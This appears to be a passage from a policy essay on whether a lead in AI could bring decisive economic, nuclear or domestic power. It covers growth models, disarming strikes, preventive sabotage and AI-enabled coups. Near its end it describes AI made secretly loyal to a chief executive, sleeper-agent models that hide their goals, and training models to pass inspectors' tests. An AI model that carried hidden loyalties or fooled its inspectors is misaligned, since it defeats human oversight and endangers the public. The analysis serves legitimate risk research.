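| 25% (the United States) | 1.6 | 3.8 months |
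| 5% | 4.2 | 1.4 months |
| 0.5% (roughly Israel) | 7.6 | 24 days |

Davidson estimates that physical capital (machines, factories and other equipment) would take about a year to double soon after AGI. At that pace, if only the United States grew for six months, its share would rise from 25% to only 32%. The doubling time would have to be much shorter for a six-month lead in AI to bring economic dominance. Kokotajlo conceded that Israel would not keep its lead if it had only 5% of the world's computing power and the United States had more than ten times as much.

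### Whether one company could outgrow the world

A company is smaller than a country but easier to coordinate, and it could refuse to sell anything that would help its rivals catch up. In an appendix, Davidson describes how an AI company might use this advantage. It would first gain a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by automating its own research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. AI would by then do nearly all mental work, so the company would control almost all of that work. The company would still need more than half of the world's physical capital.

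Davidson puts the existing stock of productive capital at about $400 trillion, far more than any company could buy, so a company trying to match it would have to build machines that build more machines. If it started with $1 trillion worth and they doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. If they doubled every year, the same growth would take nine years, and competitors would have plenty of time to develop equally good AI.

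He thought this outcome unlikely but surprisingly plausible. He later became somewhat more open to it, because the relevant moment is the end of a software intelligence explosion, when the company's AI would be much better than the first AGI. But he also came to think the most plausible case was a lead of about six months and a starting stock of about $250 billion. The stock would then have to double about every 17 days to reach $400 trillion within the lead, and he still thought the company would probably fail.

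Davidson argues that the company would also need its government not to intervene while it built an industrial base larger than any country's, though governments would have strong security reasons to intervene. It would also need suppliers such as ASML to cooperate. In his discussion with Kokotajlo, Davidson pointed out that ASML could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and work with the second-placed company. Kokotajlo thought a company with superintelligence could get around ASML by hacking it, buying it or hiring away its staff.

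### A model with three gaps

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, builds a more detailed model of a leader and a follower. A *decisive economic advantage* is an economic lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance. Sytsma stresses that it does not imply an ability to coerce anyone. The model tracks three gaps between the two sides:

- the *technology gap*, T, in how good their AI is
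- the *deployment gap*, D, in how widely they use it
- the *hardware gap*, H, in the chips, data centres and energy available to run it.

Leaving out the leader's initial head start and using simpler letters than Sytsma does, the gaps change each year as follows:

change in T = a × T + b × D

change in D = c × T + d × D

change in H = m × (income gap) + h × H

The gaps are logarithms, so zero means equality and 0.69 means the leader is twice as far along. The number *a* is the rate at which a technology gap grows or shrinks on its own. It is negative when the follower copies the leader and the gap shrinks; at −0.14, the gap halves in about five years. It is positive when better AI helps the leader build still better AI and the gap grows, as in an intelligence explosion. The numbers *d* and *h* are the corresponding rates for deployment and hardware, and Sytsma always makes them negative.

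The other numbers measure how the gaps affect one another. Wider use of AI generates experience that improves the technology (*b*), better technology encourages wider use (*c*), and higher income pays for more hardware (*m*). A country's hardware also limits how much AI it can deploy. Another equation converts the gaps into a difference in income, either at once (fast capital) or gradually as investment catches up (slow capital).

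When hardware is plentiful, the leader and follower converge only if *a* + *d* is negative and *a* × *d* is greater than *b* × *c*. Suppose *a* and *d* are both −0.2, so their product is 0.04. If *b* and *c* are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the gap closes. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the gap grows without limit, even though the follower steadily copies the leader's technology. The two sides can therefore diverge without an intelligence explosion.

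A shortage of hardware slows the leader down, but it can also keep the follower behind. With fast capital and scarce hardware, divergence occurs if

b × m > a × (h + m).

If *a* is −0.1, *h* is −0.15 and *b* is 0.5, the gap closes when *m* is 0.01, which is roughly equivalent to putting an extra 1% of national income a year into AI infrastructure. It grows when *m* is 0.1, or about 10%. DeepSeek-R1 appeared to match leading American models despite export controls. In a blog post also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma uses this example to argue that a country can match its rival's best AI and still fall behind in wealth if it has too few chips to use that AI widely.

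### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of most of these numbers, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Each run gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and followed both sides for 20 years. The most extreme outcome was an income gap of at least a hundredfold. With a hundredfold gap, a leader that invested 10% of its income in hardware would spend ten times the follower's entire annual output on it each year.

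| Head start | Capital | Gap closes | Gap grows, but stays below 100-fold | Gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
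| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

A longer head start makes extreme gaps more common but barely changes how often the gap closes. In the model, the conditions for divergence depend on the feedback between the gaps, not on the size or length of the initial lead. If the feedback favours divergence, even a one-day head start will grow. The small differences in the "gap closes" column are about as large as chance would produce.

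The size of the lead does affect how large the income gap becomes. Because the gaps are logarithms, doubling every part of the head start doubles the logarithm of the income gap in every later year, which squares the ratio of the incomes. A leader that would have been 10 times richer is instead 100 times richer.

In this model, a six-month head start is a period during which the leader gets an extra push in technology, deployment and hardware, which is different from a rival being six months behind. The strength of the push varies from run to run, but on average, before any feedback, three months of it makes the leader about 13% better on each measure and 24 months makes it about 2.7 times better. The results therefore aren't the odds that a country with a six-month lag would fall hopelessly behind, and the model has no critical length of lead.

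"Divergence" can also be very mild. Where the gap grew but stayed below a hundredfold, the leader was on average only about 30% richer than the follower after 20 years. The follower might hardly notice that it was bound to fall further behind.

The hundredfold cases usually take years to develop. Sytsma puts the median at about 10 years where AI progress reinforces itself and about 14.5 years where it doesn't, though a few of the self-reinforcing cases take only three. These periods are much longer than the few-month lags people usually discuss in AI, so the follower would have years to see what was happening.

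### How much depends on one number

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942, or 96%, had a positive value of *a*, meaning that AI progress reinforced itself. Another 80 depended mainly on the reinvestment of income in hardware, and 2 on the feedback between use and improvement alone. How often runs reach a hundredfold gap therefore depends heavily on the range from which Sytsma drew *a*.

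That range runs from −0.30 to 0.50, with every value equally likely, so *a* is positive in 62.5% of draws (0.50 out of a total width of 0.80). A positive *a* practically guarantees divergence, because *d* is always negative, so *a* × *d* is negative too and can't exceed *b* × *c*. The choice of range therefore practically guaranteed that more than three-fifths of the runs would diverge.

About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs would have had a positive *a*, and roughly 78% of these reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the other 1,500. If Sytsma had drawn *a* from −0.30 to 0.10 instead, only a quarter of the values would have been positive. At the same rates, the share of all runs reaching a hundredfold gap would have fallen from 51% to about 24%. It would probably have fallen further, since weaker feedback takes longer to produce such a gap.

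The upper limit of 0.50 comes from a rough calculation. Eth and Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, find that AI software is probably improving fast enough for automated research to make progress keep accelerating. Sytsma uses their figure of a doubling in software efficiency every six months, or growth of about 1.4 a year on a logarithmic scale. He assumes that automating research makes progress four times as fast, which adds three times 1.4, or 4.2, to yearly growth. He then assumes that half of this extra growth matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the advantage survives copying by the follower, which gives about 0.53.

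The last of these assumptions is a guess about diffusion, which Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about. If only a tenth of the advantage survived, the upper limit would be about 0.21. The calculation also gives a fixed amount by which the leader pulls ahead each year while it alone has automated research, whereas a positive *a* makes the gap grow in proportion to its size for all 20 years. A follower that automated its own research six months later would remove at least part of the fixed advantage.

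Sytsma tested several other choices. Lowering capital's share of income from 0.3 to 0.1 changed the share of runs with a decisive advantage by less than one percentage point. Counting fiftyfold gaps instead of hundredfold ones raised that share by about one point. Neither test addresses the range of *a*. The model also keeps every feedback constant, although followers might copy faster as the gap widened, because there would be more to copy. Sytsma notes that faster copying would make divergence less common and could turn endless divergence into a very large but limited gap.

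The percentages are therefore not forecasts, and Sytsma does not present them as such. The contrast between 78% and 5% is more informative than the average of 51%, because it shows that a head start does little in this model when AI progress does not reinforce itself. The model can't predict whether AI progress will reinforce itself.

### What a follower could do about it

Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower waits until the leader is five times richer and then tries to slow it down. One policy, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to advanced computing and makes its hardware harder to expand. The table shows how often this prevented a hundredfold gap within the 20 years.

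| Strength of denial | With self-reinforcing AI progress | Without it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |

The second column is based on only about 80 runs, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. Without self-reinforcing progress, the leader depends on a chain of investment, hardware and use that the follower can interrupt. If progress is self-reinforcing and strong denial doesn't prevent the hundredfold gap, it delays the gap by an average of only 1.3 years. A milder policy of keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets was much less effective. At its strongest, it prevented 0.8% of the hundredfold gaps with self-reinforcing progress and 19.3% of those without.

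Acting earlier helps the follower. When progress reinforces itself, strong denial prevents about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps if the follower starts early. Sytsma concludes that when a follower acts may matter more than how forcefully it acts. When progress does not reinforce itself, however, strong denial works about as well over a range of early starting points.

These results partly reflect how mild the policies are. Even strong denial lowers *a* by only 0.06, while *a* can be as high as 0.50. In most runs with self-reinforcing progress, denial slows the feedback but doesn't reverse it. A blockade, or an attack that destroyed the leader's data centres, could have a far larger effect, and a government that expected to become a hundred times poorer than its rival would have reason to consider either.

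Neither model includes a military response. Davidson sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop one from pulling ahead, and the follower in Sytsma's model can only restrict technology and markets. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race between the United States and China as a game in which both sides gain most from cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. If a leader needs ten years to become a hundred times richer than its rival, the leader's economy would have to survive any sabotage by that rival in the meantime.

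## Whether an AI leader could disarm a nuclear rival

A country far behind in AI and wealth can still destroy the leader's largest cities if some of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack. Strategists call this ability to retaliate after a first attack *second-strike capability*. It is the hardest obstacle for a controller, because the weaker country doesn't need to match the leader's AI or win a battle. A few surviving warheads and a way to deliver them may be enough to deter the leader from attempting conquest.

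The political scientist James Fearon develops this argument in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He follows the strategist Thomas Schelling, who held that nuclear weapons changed war mainly because a country can use them against an enemy's population without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, make a similar point in an interview with the non-profit 80,000 Hours. The United States and South Korea have combined economies about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet they have had little success forcing its government to give up anything it cares about. That gap is ten times the one Sytsma counted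 as extreme, so even an extreme economic lead might not let a country dictate to a nuclear-armed rival.

Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid the stronger one. Nuclear weapons therefore protect a country's survival much better than its lesser interests. Fearon accepts that the first country to exploit AGI on the battlefield might seize marginal territory, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

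*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a similar distinction between "subnuclear dominance" and a "strategic monopoly". A state with subnuclear dominance could subdue its adversaries in many ways but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons, while a state with a strategic monopoly would no longer have to fear those weapons and could do as it liked with its adversaries. Only a strategic monopoly would amount to a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear power. To get one, the leader would have to destroy the rival's weapons before launch, intercept them in flight, or stop the launch order from getting through.

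### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

A country can hide its nuclear weapons on submarines, or on trucks that move between hiding places. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine AI that makes the ocean "transparent" and pinpoints every mobile launcher. Rendall and colleagues list Aschenbrenner among the other writers who worry about this.

Pimpale (2026) makes the most detailed case that an AI leader could disarm a nuclear rival, in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. Satellite radar can sometimes detect the wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface, and lasers on satellites might detect submarines within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Underwater drones could then follow each submarine. Pimpale argues that cost, rather than physics, has kept anyone from doing this on the necessary scale, and that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware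 about ten times cheaper to develop and build.

Winter-Levy doubts that AI would let an attacker find a rival's submarines. The attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles of water that blocks radar almost completely and is full of other noise. Submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. The attacker would need a huge number of underwater drones, and would have to put some of its sensors in waters where the rival could sabotage them. The rival could also jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Fearon passes on a suggestion that, if submarines did become easy to find in the oceans, countries could move their missile submarines into large lakes such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy submarine-hunters couldn't follow.

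AI is better suited to finding mobile launchers. Winter-Levy says the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process, and photographs of Chinese launchers are public because China displays them in parades. AI could greatly reduce the area an attacker has to search and bombard.

The area where a mobile launcher could be depends on how recently the attacker saw it and how fast it can drive. A launcher last seen 20 minutes ago, moving at 60 kilometres an hour over open ground, could be anywhere within about 1,260 square kilometres. At twice the speed, the area would be about 5,000 square kilometres. Roads and terrain would make the real area smaller, and continuous tracking would remove most of the uncertainty. But the defender can counter tracking cheaply, with measures such as netting over roads and decoy vehicles. If a country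 had 100 launchers and 900 decoys that the attacker couldn't tell apart, the attacker would have to destroy all 1,000 vehicles.

None of these measures requires AI as good as the attacker's, though a near-peer rival's AI would make them more effective. The rival could train its own detection system on similar data and keep changing its decoys until they fooled that system. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Edward Geist of RAND argues that AI used as a "fog of war machine" may improve deception enough for nuclear deterrence to hold. Hendrycks and colleagues list the same machine among weapons that might undermine deterrence, since an attacker could use it to conceal its intentions. Both uses are plausible, but the defender probably gains more, because it only has to keep some weapons hidden, while the attacker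 has to see through every deception at once.

### Stopping the missiles that survive

A leader with good missile defences wouldn't have to destroy every weapon on the ground. At present, though, defenders are at a great disadvantage. Lalwani explains that they have less than 30 minutes to detect a launch, track possibly hundreds of missiles moving at 20 times the speed of sound, and hit them. Attackers can add decoys that cost much less than interceptors. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

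Pimpale thinks AI could reverse this disadvantage by making interceptors cheap. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the attacker can afford to build more missiles than the defender can stop. If the interceptor cost only $100,000, the defender could outbuild the attacker. The leader could then keep tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, an idea the United States abandoned because of its cost.

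The example needs a much larger saving than Pimpale predicts. It assumes the interceptor's cost falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000, whereas the tenfold fall he expects would bring it down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. His evidence doesn't clearly support even a tenfold fall. He looks at the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28–48% of their money on research and development and another 21–22% on administration and sales. If AI did all of that work for nothing, costs would fall only two- to threefold. For a tenfold fall, production would also have to become 70–80% cheaper. But Pimpale points out that production includes a lot of desk work, and that some components cost far more than their materials. For example, a device that satellites use to work out which way they are facing can cost over $100,000, though its parts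 may cost only a few thousand.

He also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same, which fits an unprepared defender much better than a near-peer. If slightly weaker AI cut the cost of the rival's missiles to a fifth, or $200,000 each, a $1 million interceptor would again cost much more than the missile it targets.

Even a perfect defence against ballistic missiles would leave other ways to deliver a warhead. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can cross oceans, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. Fearon adds that countries could use missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle weapons across a border in advance. He says an AI that could prevent all of this would be remarkable.

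### Blocking the order to retaliate

Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible way AI might help to disable a nuclear command network, and also the hardest to assess. A rival cannot launch its weapons if nobody can order the crews to fire them. The American network has more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. An AI that is very good at finding software flaws might find a way into some of them. Pimpale doubts that an attacker could disable early-warning systems outright, but thinks it could confuse or delay them.

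Countries have prepared for the loss of their leaders and communications. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions for the captain if a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand, designed to retaliate automatically if its leadership was gone. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit by a large nuclear weapon. A country that fears better hackers can also disconnect more of its equipment from outside networks and give its crews printed tables of random codes.

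Fearon stresses that a cyberattack would disable a network only temporarily. The weapons would still exist, so the attacker would have to destroy them or overthrow the government before engineers restored communications. A cyberattack would therefore mostly give the attacker time for a physical attack. Winter-Levy says that an attacker preparing a cyberattack would probably need to stay hidden inside the rival's network for a long time, and that a rival that discovered the intrusion might take it for the start of a nuclear war.

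Fearon admits he isn't sure what anyone could do about an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the system's operators or the country's leaders. But he also isn't sure that nuclear weapons would be among the five biggest problems in such a world.

### Why destroying 95% might not be enough

Suppose a rival has 300 warheads, and the leader has the same chance, p, of stopping each one, whether on the ground or in flight. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of stopping all 300 is p^300.

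| Chance of stopping each warhead | Average number that get through | Chance that none gets through |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 30 | 2 in 100 trillion |
| 95% | 15 | 2 in 10 million |
| 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 99.8% | 0.6 | 55% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |

An attack with a 95% chance of stopping each warhead leaves 15 on average, and it has almost no chance of stopping them all. To have an even chance of stopping every warhead, the leader needs about a 99.8% chance of stopping each one.

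Combining two methods makes this less extreme. If a first strike destroys 95% of the warheads and interceptors stop 95% of the rest, only one warhead in 400 gets through on average, and the chance that none gets through rises to 47%. But if the rival doubles its arsenal to 600 warheads, that chance falls to 22%.

In reality the outcomes wouldn't be independent, because many warheads share a submarine and all of them depend to some extent on the same command system. Suppose the 300 warheads are on ten submarines, 30 on each, and the attacker has a 95% chance of sinking each submarine. The average number of surviving warheads is still 15, but the chance that none survives is now 60%. If the attacker instead has a 95% chance of silencing the entire command system for long enough to destroy the weapons, the average is again 15, but the chance that none survives is 95%, and in the other 5% of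 cases the rival still has all 300.

An attack on something the weapons share is therefore much more promising than the table suggests, so the uncertainty about cyberattacks matters a great deal. But the decision to attack then depends on one estimate. If the true chance of silencing the command system is 50% rather than 95%, the attacker runs a 50% risk of retaliation against its own cities. A single weakness can also hurt the attacker, because one type of decoy that fools its detection system could save dozens of launchers at once.

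The leader would find it very hard to learn which estimate is right. To be 95% sure that a method works at least 99.8% of the time, the leader would need about 1,500 realistic trials in a row without a failure. The leader can test an interceptor or a sensor many times, but can't rehearse the whole attack against the rival's actual submarines, launchers and networks. Winter-Levy notes that even a trial of the malware on the real network could look like the start of a first strike. The leader could practise on a simulation, but its accuracy would depend on how much the leader knew about some of the rival's most closely guarded secrets. Better AI would improve the simulation, but the leader still wouldn't know what was missing from it.

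Whether a leader would insist on complete success is partly a political question. Winter-Levy describes a long-running dispute among nuclear strategists. Many academics think that stopping 90% of a large arsenal hardly matters if the other 10% gets through. US policy has long aimed at "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Luisa Rodriguez, the interviewer, found it plausible that a government would see an attack by five weapons very differently from an attack by 300. If so, a leader wouldn't need 99.8%, and a credible threat to strike might win concessions even if the leader never carried it out. Still, a government that is already ahead would be risking several of its cities to gain control of a country that isn't attacking it.

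Pimpale thinks the "nuclear taboo", the moral reluctance to use nuclear weapons at all, is another obstacle, but that precision could weaken it. A missile that lands within metres of its target can carry a much smaller warhead, which might reduce the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands. Winter-Levy doubts that disarming a country would amount to ruling it. The United States had far better technology than its opponents in Vietnam and against the Taliban, but it lost both wars.

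### How long the leader would need

Winter-Levy says the outcome depends mainly on whether AI progress turns into a usable advantage faster than threatened countries can adapt. If it does, a "window of vulnerability" opens, during which a deterrent that used to be safe no longer is.

Some opportunities to disarm a rival could arise without warning. Winter-Levy points out that if AI suddenly became much better at interpreting images and signals that the United States already collects, other countries might not know. A lead of a few months is most valuable here, because the leader has to build very little. Better interpretation might expose most of a country's mobile launchers, but it wouldn't find submarines that no existing sensor can detect, and it wouldn't shoot down missiles.

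For those jobs, the leader would have to launch satellites, fill large parts of the ocean with drones and build thousands of interceptors. Rivals would see most of this. Suppose the work takes four years and the rival's AI is six months behind. Even if the rival waits until its AI matches what the leader had at the start, it still has three and a half years to respond. It could build decoys and more launchers, or develop ways to destroy the satellites. An industrial boom like the one in *AI 2027* could shorten the four years considerably, but the rival's factories would probably be growing quickly too.

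A rival can be slow to respond if the weapons it relies on take decades to replace. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that from 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040 the technology would have advanced by a century's worth of ordinary progress, before the last of twelve planned American missile submarines went on its first patrol. A country six months behind would be only five years of ordinary progress behind and might understand how the leader's sensors worked, but it would still have its old submarines. However, the example speeds up only sensing. Faster research would presumably also improve decoys, jamming and quieter engines, some of which a country could add to existing submarines.

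The Cold War offers a partial precedent. Winter-Levy cites research by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green on how the US Navy became unexpectedly good at tracking Soviet submarines from roughly the 1960s to the 1980s. The submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and the Soviet Union was slow to respond. This shows that a great power can neglect a serious weakness for years. But tracking the submarines didn't let the United States destroy the whole Soviet arsenal, partly because they were only one part of it.

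A rival's response could make everyone less safe even if it preserved deterrence. Countries that fear a disarming strike may plan to launch as soon as their sensors indicate an attack, or let junior commanders decide when to fire. Both measures make a first strike less likely to succeed, but they also increase the risk of accidental war.

### Whether rivals would attack the AI project first

Rivals might also try to stop the leader's AI before it threatens their weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage already restrains the great powers, and they call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a state bid aggressively for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps first by secretly spoiling its training runs and in the extreme case by bombing its data centres. They think this would be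 relatively easy. To keep the arrangement stable, they want states to say in advance what would provoke them, place data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside.

As a precedent for preventive action, they note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But it didn't attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

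In 2025, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney published an essay titled *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash at RAND, examines what would make countries more or less likely to start a war over AGI. The newsletter Import AI reports that their answer depends heavily on whether leaders believe in powerful AI. Rendall and colleagues cite both works for the view that China or the United States would be unlikely to go to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless.

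In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues gave several reasons to doubt that rivals would attack. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a project, and bombing data centres could start a nuclear war. But they don't rule out an attack, because the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis and a government might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI was visibly going through an intelligence explosion. They also note that Aschenbrenner's plan seems to rest on the assumptions that China would not start a preventive war while the United States built superintelligence, and that the United States could then intimidate or disarm China at an acceptable cost.

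A rival's beliefs may matter more than the leader's actual capabilities. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike were impossible. A government that trusts its submarines has little reason to bomb a data centre, but if it loses that trust, it has a strong reason to act quickly, while most of its weapons still work. A leader that openly builds a disarming force would therefore face a dangerous period in which its rival is alarmed and still able to retaliate.

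Secret sabotage carries less risk, because the victim may not know whom to blame, but it may also achieve less. A three-month setback would erase half of a six-month lead but little of a lead of several years. A follower can also try to survive the leader's progress rather than stop it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends a similar approach for the United States, which would make its systems more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons, whoever wins the race.

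### Methods that nobody has thought of

People can already describe all the methods discussed so far. A superintelligence might find others, just as by 1950 there were ways to attack a country that nobody in 1900 could have listed. Hendrycks and colleagues include "unknown unknowns" in their list of possible superweapons.

Fearon compares such arguments to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go along, because someone can always reply to a proposed defence that the AI will defeat it. He adds that if AI could do anything that physics allows, racing to build it would be a poor response, because people couldn't trust even their own government with such power. He prefers to ask what a superintelligence would struggle to do. For example, if a general privately tossed a coin to choose between two plans, it couldn't predict the result, because it wouldn't have the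 necessary information. Geist goes further and argues that combining all the sensor data for a disarming strike may be mathematically beyond any computer. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far.

Rendall and colleagues reply that something can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. They are right that Fearon's argument can't establish that deterrence is safe. The limits he identifies rule out very little, as he acknowledges, and deciding by coin toss protects a plan of attack much better than it protects a submarine the enemy can already see.

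There may be methods nobody knows of yet, so we can't rule out that an AI could someday disarm a nuclear power. But that isn't a reason to think a particular lead would be enough. Nobody can say whether an unknown method would take a week or ten years to put into practice, or whether an AI six months behind would find a defence. The rival's AI might also discover new ways to hide weapons or retaliate, and the rival needs only one of them to work.

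The leader would still have the advantage of surprise if its AI were first to find a quick way to disarm the rival, particularly one that needed no new hardware. The leader's government would then have to decide whether to trust the AI about an untried attack that no human adviser could fully evaluate, knowing that a mistake could lead to the destruction of its own cities.

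## Seizing power inside one country

A controller's opponents at home can't retaliate with nuclear weapons, and most of them have no AI project of their own. Legislators, judges and voters use whatever AI a company or the government allows them. If a few people keep the strongest systems to themselves, everyone else in the country could be in nearly the same position as an unprepared defender.

Domestic opponents can be even further behind than a foreign rival. Suppose an American company uses its best model internally for six months before releasing it, and a Chinese competitor is three months behind. A US senator who relies on released models is six months behind the company, twice as far behind as the Chinese competitor.

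*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, April 2025) analyses how a small group could exploit this with future AI that surpasses top human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. Such AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation coups have always needed, carry hidden loyalties to the people who built it, and give a few people abilities that nobody else in the country has.

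### Why ten soldiers can be enough

Davidson told 80,000 Hours that more than 200 military coups succeeded in the second half of the twentieth century, mostly outside mature democracies. Some needed very few people. *AI-enabled coups* cites research by the political scientist Erica De Bruin, who counts 150 soldiers in a coup in Gabon in the 1960s, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and only 10 in Ghana in 1981.

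Ten soldiers can't defeat an army, so they have to persuade it not to fight. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain that soldiers don't want to kill one another, so in a crisis most of them try to join whichever side will win. Plotters therefore seize a radio station and announce that they have already won, or they gather the top commanders, declare that everyone present supports the coup, and wait to see whether anybody objects. A minority can win this way because the soldiers who don't support the coup never find out that they are the majority.

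The same reasoning usually protects democracies. Soldiers expect other soldiers to obey the constitution, so nobody wants to be the first to join a coup.

Keeping power takes much more cooperation than seizing it. Davidson describes a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular throughout society that it handed power back to a more democratic one. The country couldn't function well unless other people were willing to carry out the soldiers' orders. But popular support doesn't guarantee a government's survival. In March 1973, the vote for Chilean president Salvador Allende's coalition rose to 44%. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) recounts that he could do little when the armed forces turned against him that September.

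### Soldiers and officials who never refuse

Robots that replaced soldiers could obey one person regardless of the law or which side was going to win. AI could also do the work of officials who resigned and workers who went on strike, so with AI, Ghana's generals might have been able to stay in power.

Such a coup doesn't require a lead in AI. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, asked why other people wouldn't use their own AI to stop it. Davidson answered that the government controls the robots, so nobody else can install different software on them. A court might have an equally good AI to advise it but would still command no troops, whereas a foreign government has troops of its own.

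The loyal force could also be small. Davidson thinks 10% of a country's military AI might be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Instructing military AI to stay out of politics could therefore help a coup succeed, even though it sounds like a safeguard.

The plotters would need time, however, because the armed forces must first buy and deploy the robots. A head of state could push for this openly. In one scenario in *AI-enabled coups*, tension with a rival power leads officials to deploy robot soldiers in a hurry. The makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't make clear which comes first. Davidson thinks the spirit of the US Constitution forbids an army that obeys only the president, but he isn't confident that its text does.

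Power could also shift more gradually. Palladium's *War by Other Means* argues that drones and industrial automation are already leading governments to rely on fewer people for work and war. *Extreme power concentration*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, says democracies prevent coups mainly through legitimacy, professional norms and the many officials who can block a decision. These safeguards all depend on a usurper needing many people to cooperate. The post adds that automation would shift power even if several groups had equally good AI.

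Hadshar has since argued that there might not be a coup at all. Qureshi, introducing an interview with her, describes her concern that laws, elections and strikes could continue but stop restraining an elite with vast AI workforces. In one respect this would be harder to resist than a coup, because soldiers and citizens might never have to choose a side.

### Loyalties hidden in the software

A company's leaders don't command an army, so they would probably have to act in secret. *AI-enabled coups* describes a chief executive who replaces most employees with obedient AI and orders it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to the chief executive. Those models pass the loyalty on to their successors, which eventually help design military robots. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", experimental models that hide their goals until they have a chance to act on them.

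The company would need a lead over the people who inspect its models, but not necessarily over anyone else. It could find out what tests the inspectors use and train a model to pass them, while the inspectors wouldn't know what to look for. If no other organisation had AI good enough to examine the models, a modest lead in capability might be enough.

But the company would have to stay ahead of the inspectors for a long time. Davidson points out that somebody might invent a better test five years later and try it on a stored copy of the model. Employees might also find the training records. And because a general-purpose model wouldn't control every weapon directly, it would have to pass its loyalty on to hundreds of specialised systems while contractors and military security staff, who already look for Chinese interference, checked the designs. Davidson thinks this might be impossible.

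A president could avoid most of these problems by demanding loyalty in public. A company coup seems harder in this respect, although the company would start with the best AI and a president would have to get access to it.

### When only a few people have the best AI

Exclusive access is the closest domestic equivalent of an AI overpowering unprepared people. *AI-enabled coups* cites Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that better software alone will bring three years of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2, which could write passable paragraphs, and ChatGPT. At that pace, delaying a model's release by one month would put the public nine months behind in ordinary progress. The estimate implies that Davidson thought slower progress was more likely than not.

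Foreign rivals can shorten their lag through research, but a legislature usually has no AI researchers and has to wait until somebody supplies a better model. A company can therefore widen its lead over domestic opponents just by keeping a model to itself for longer.

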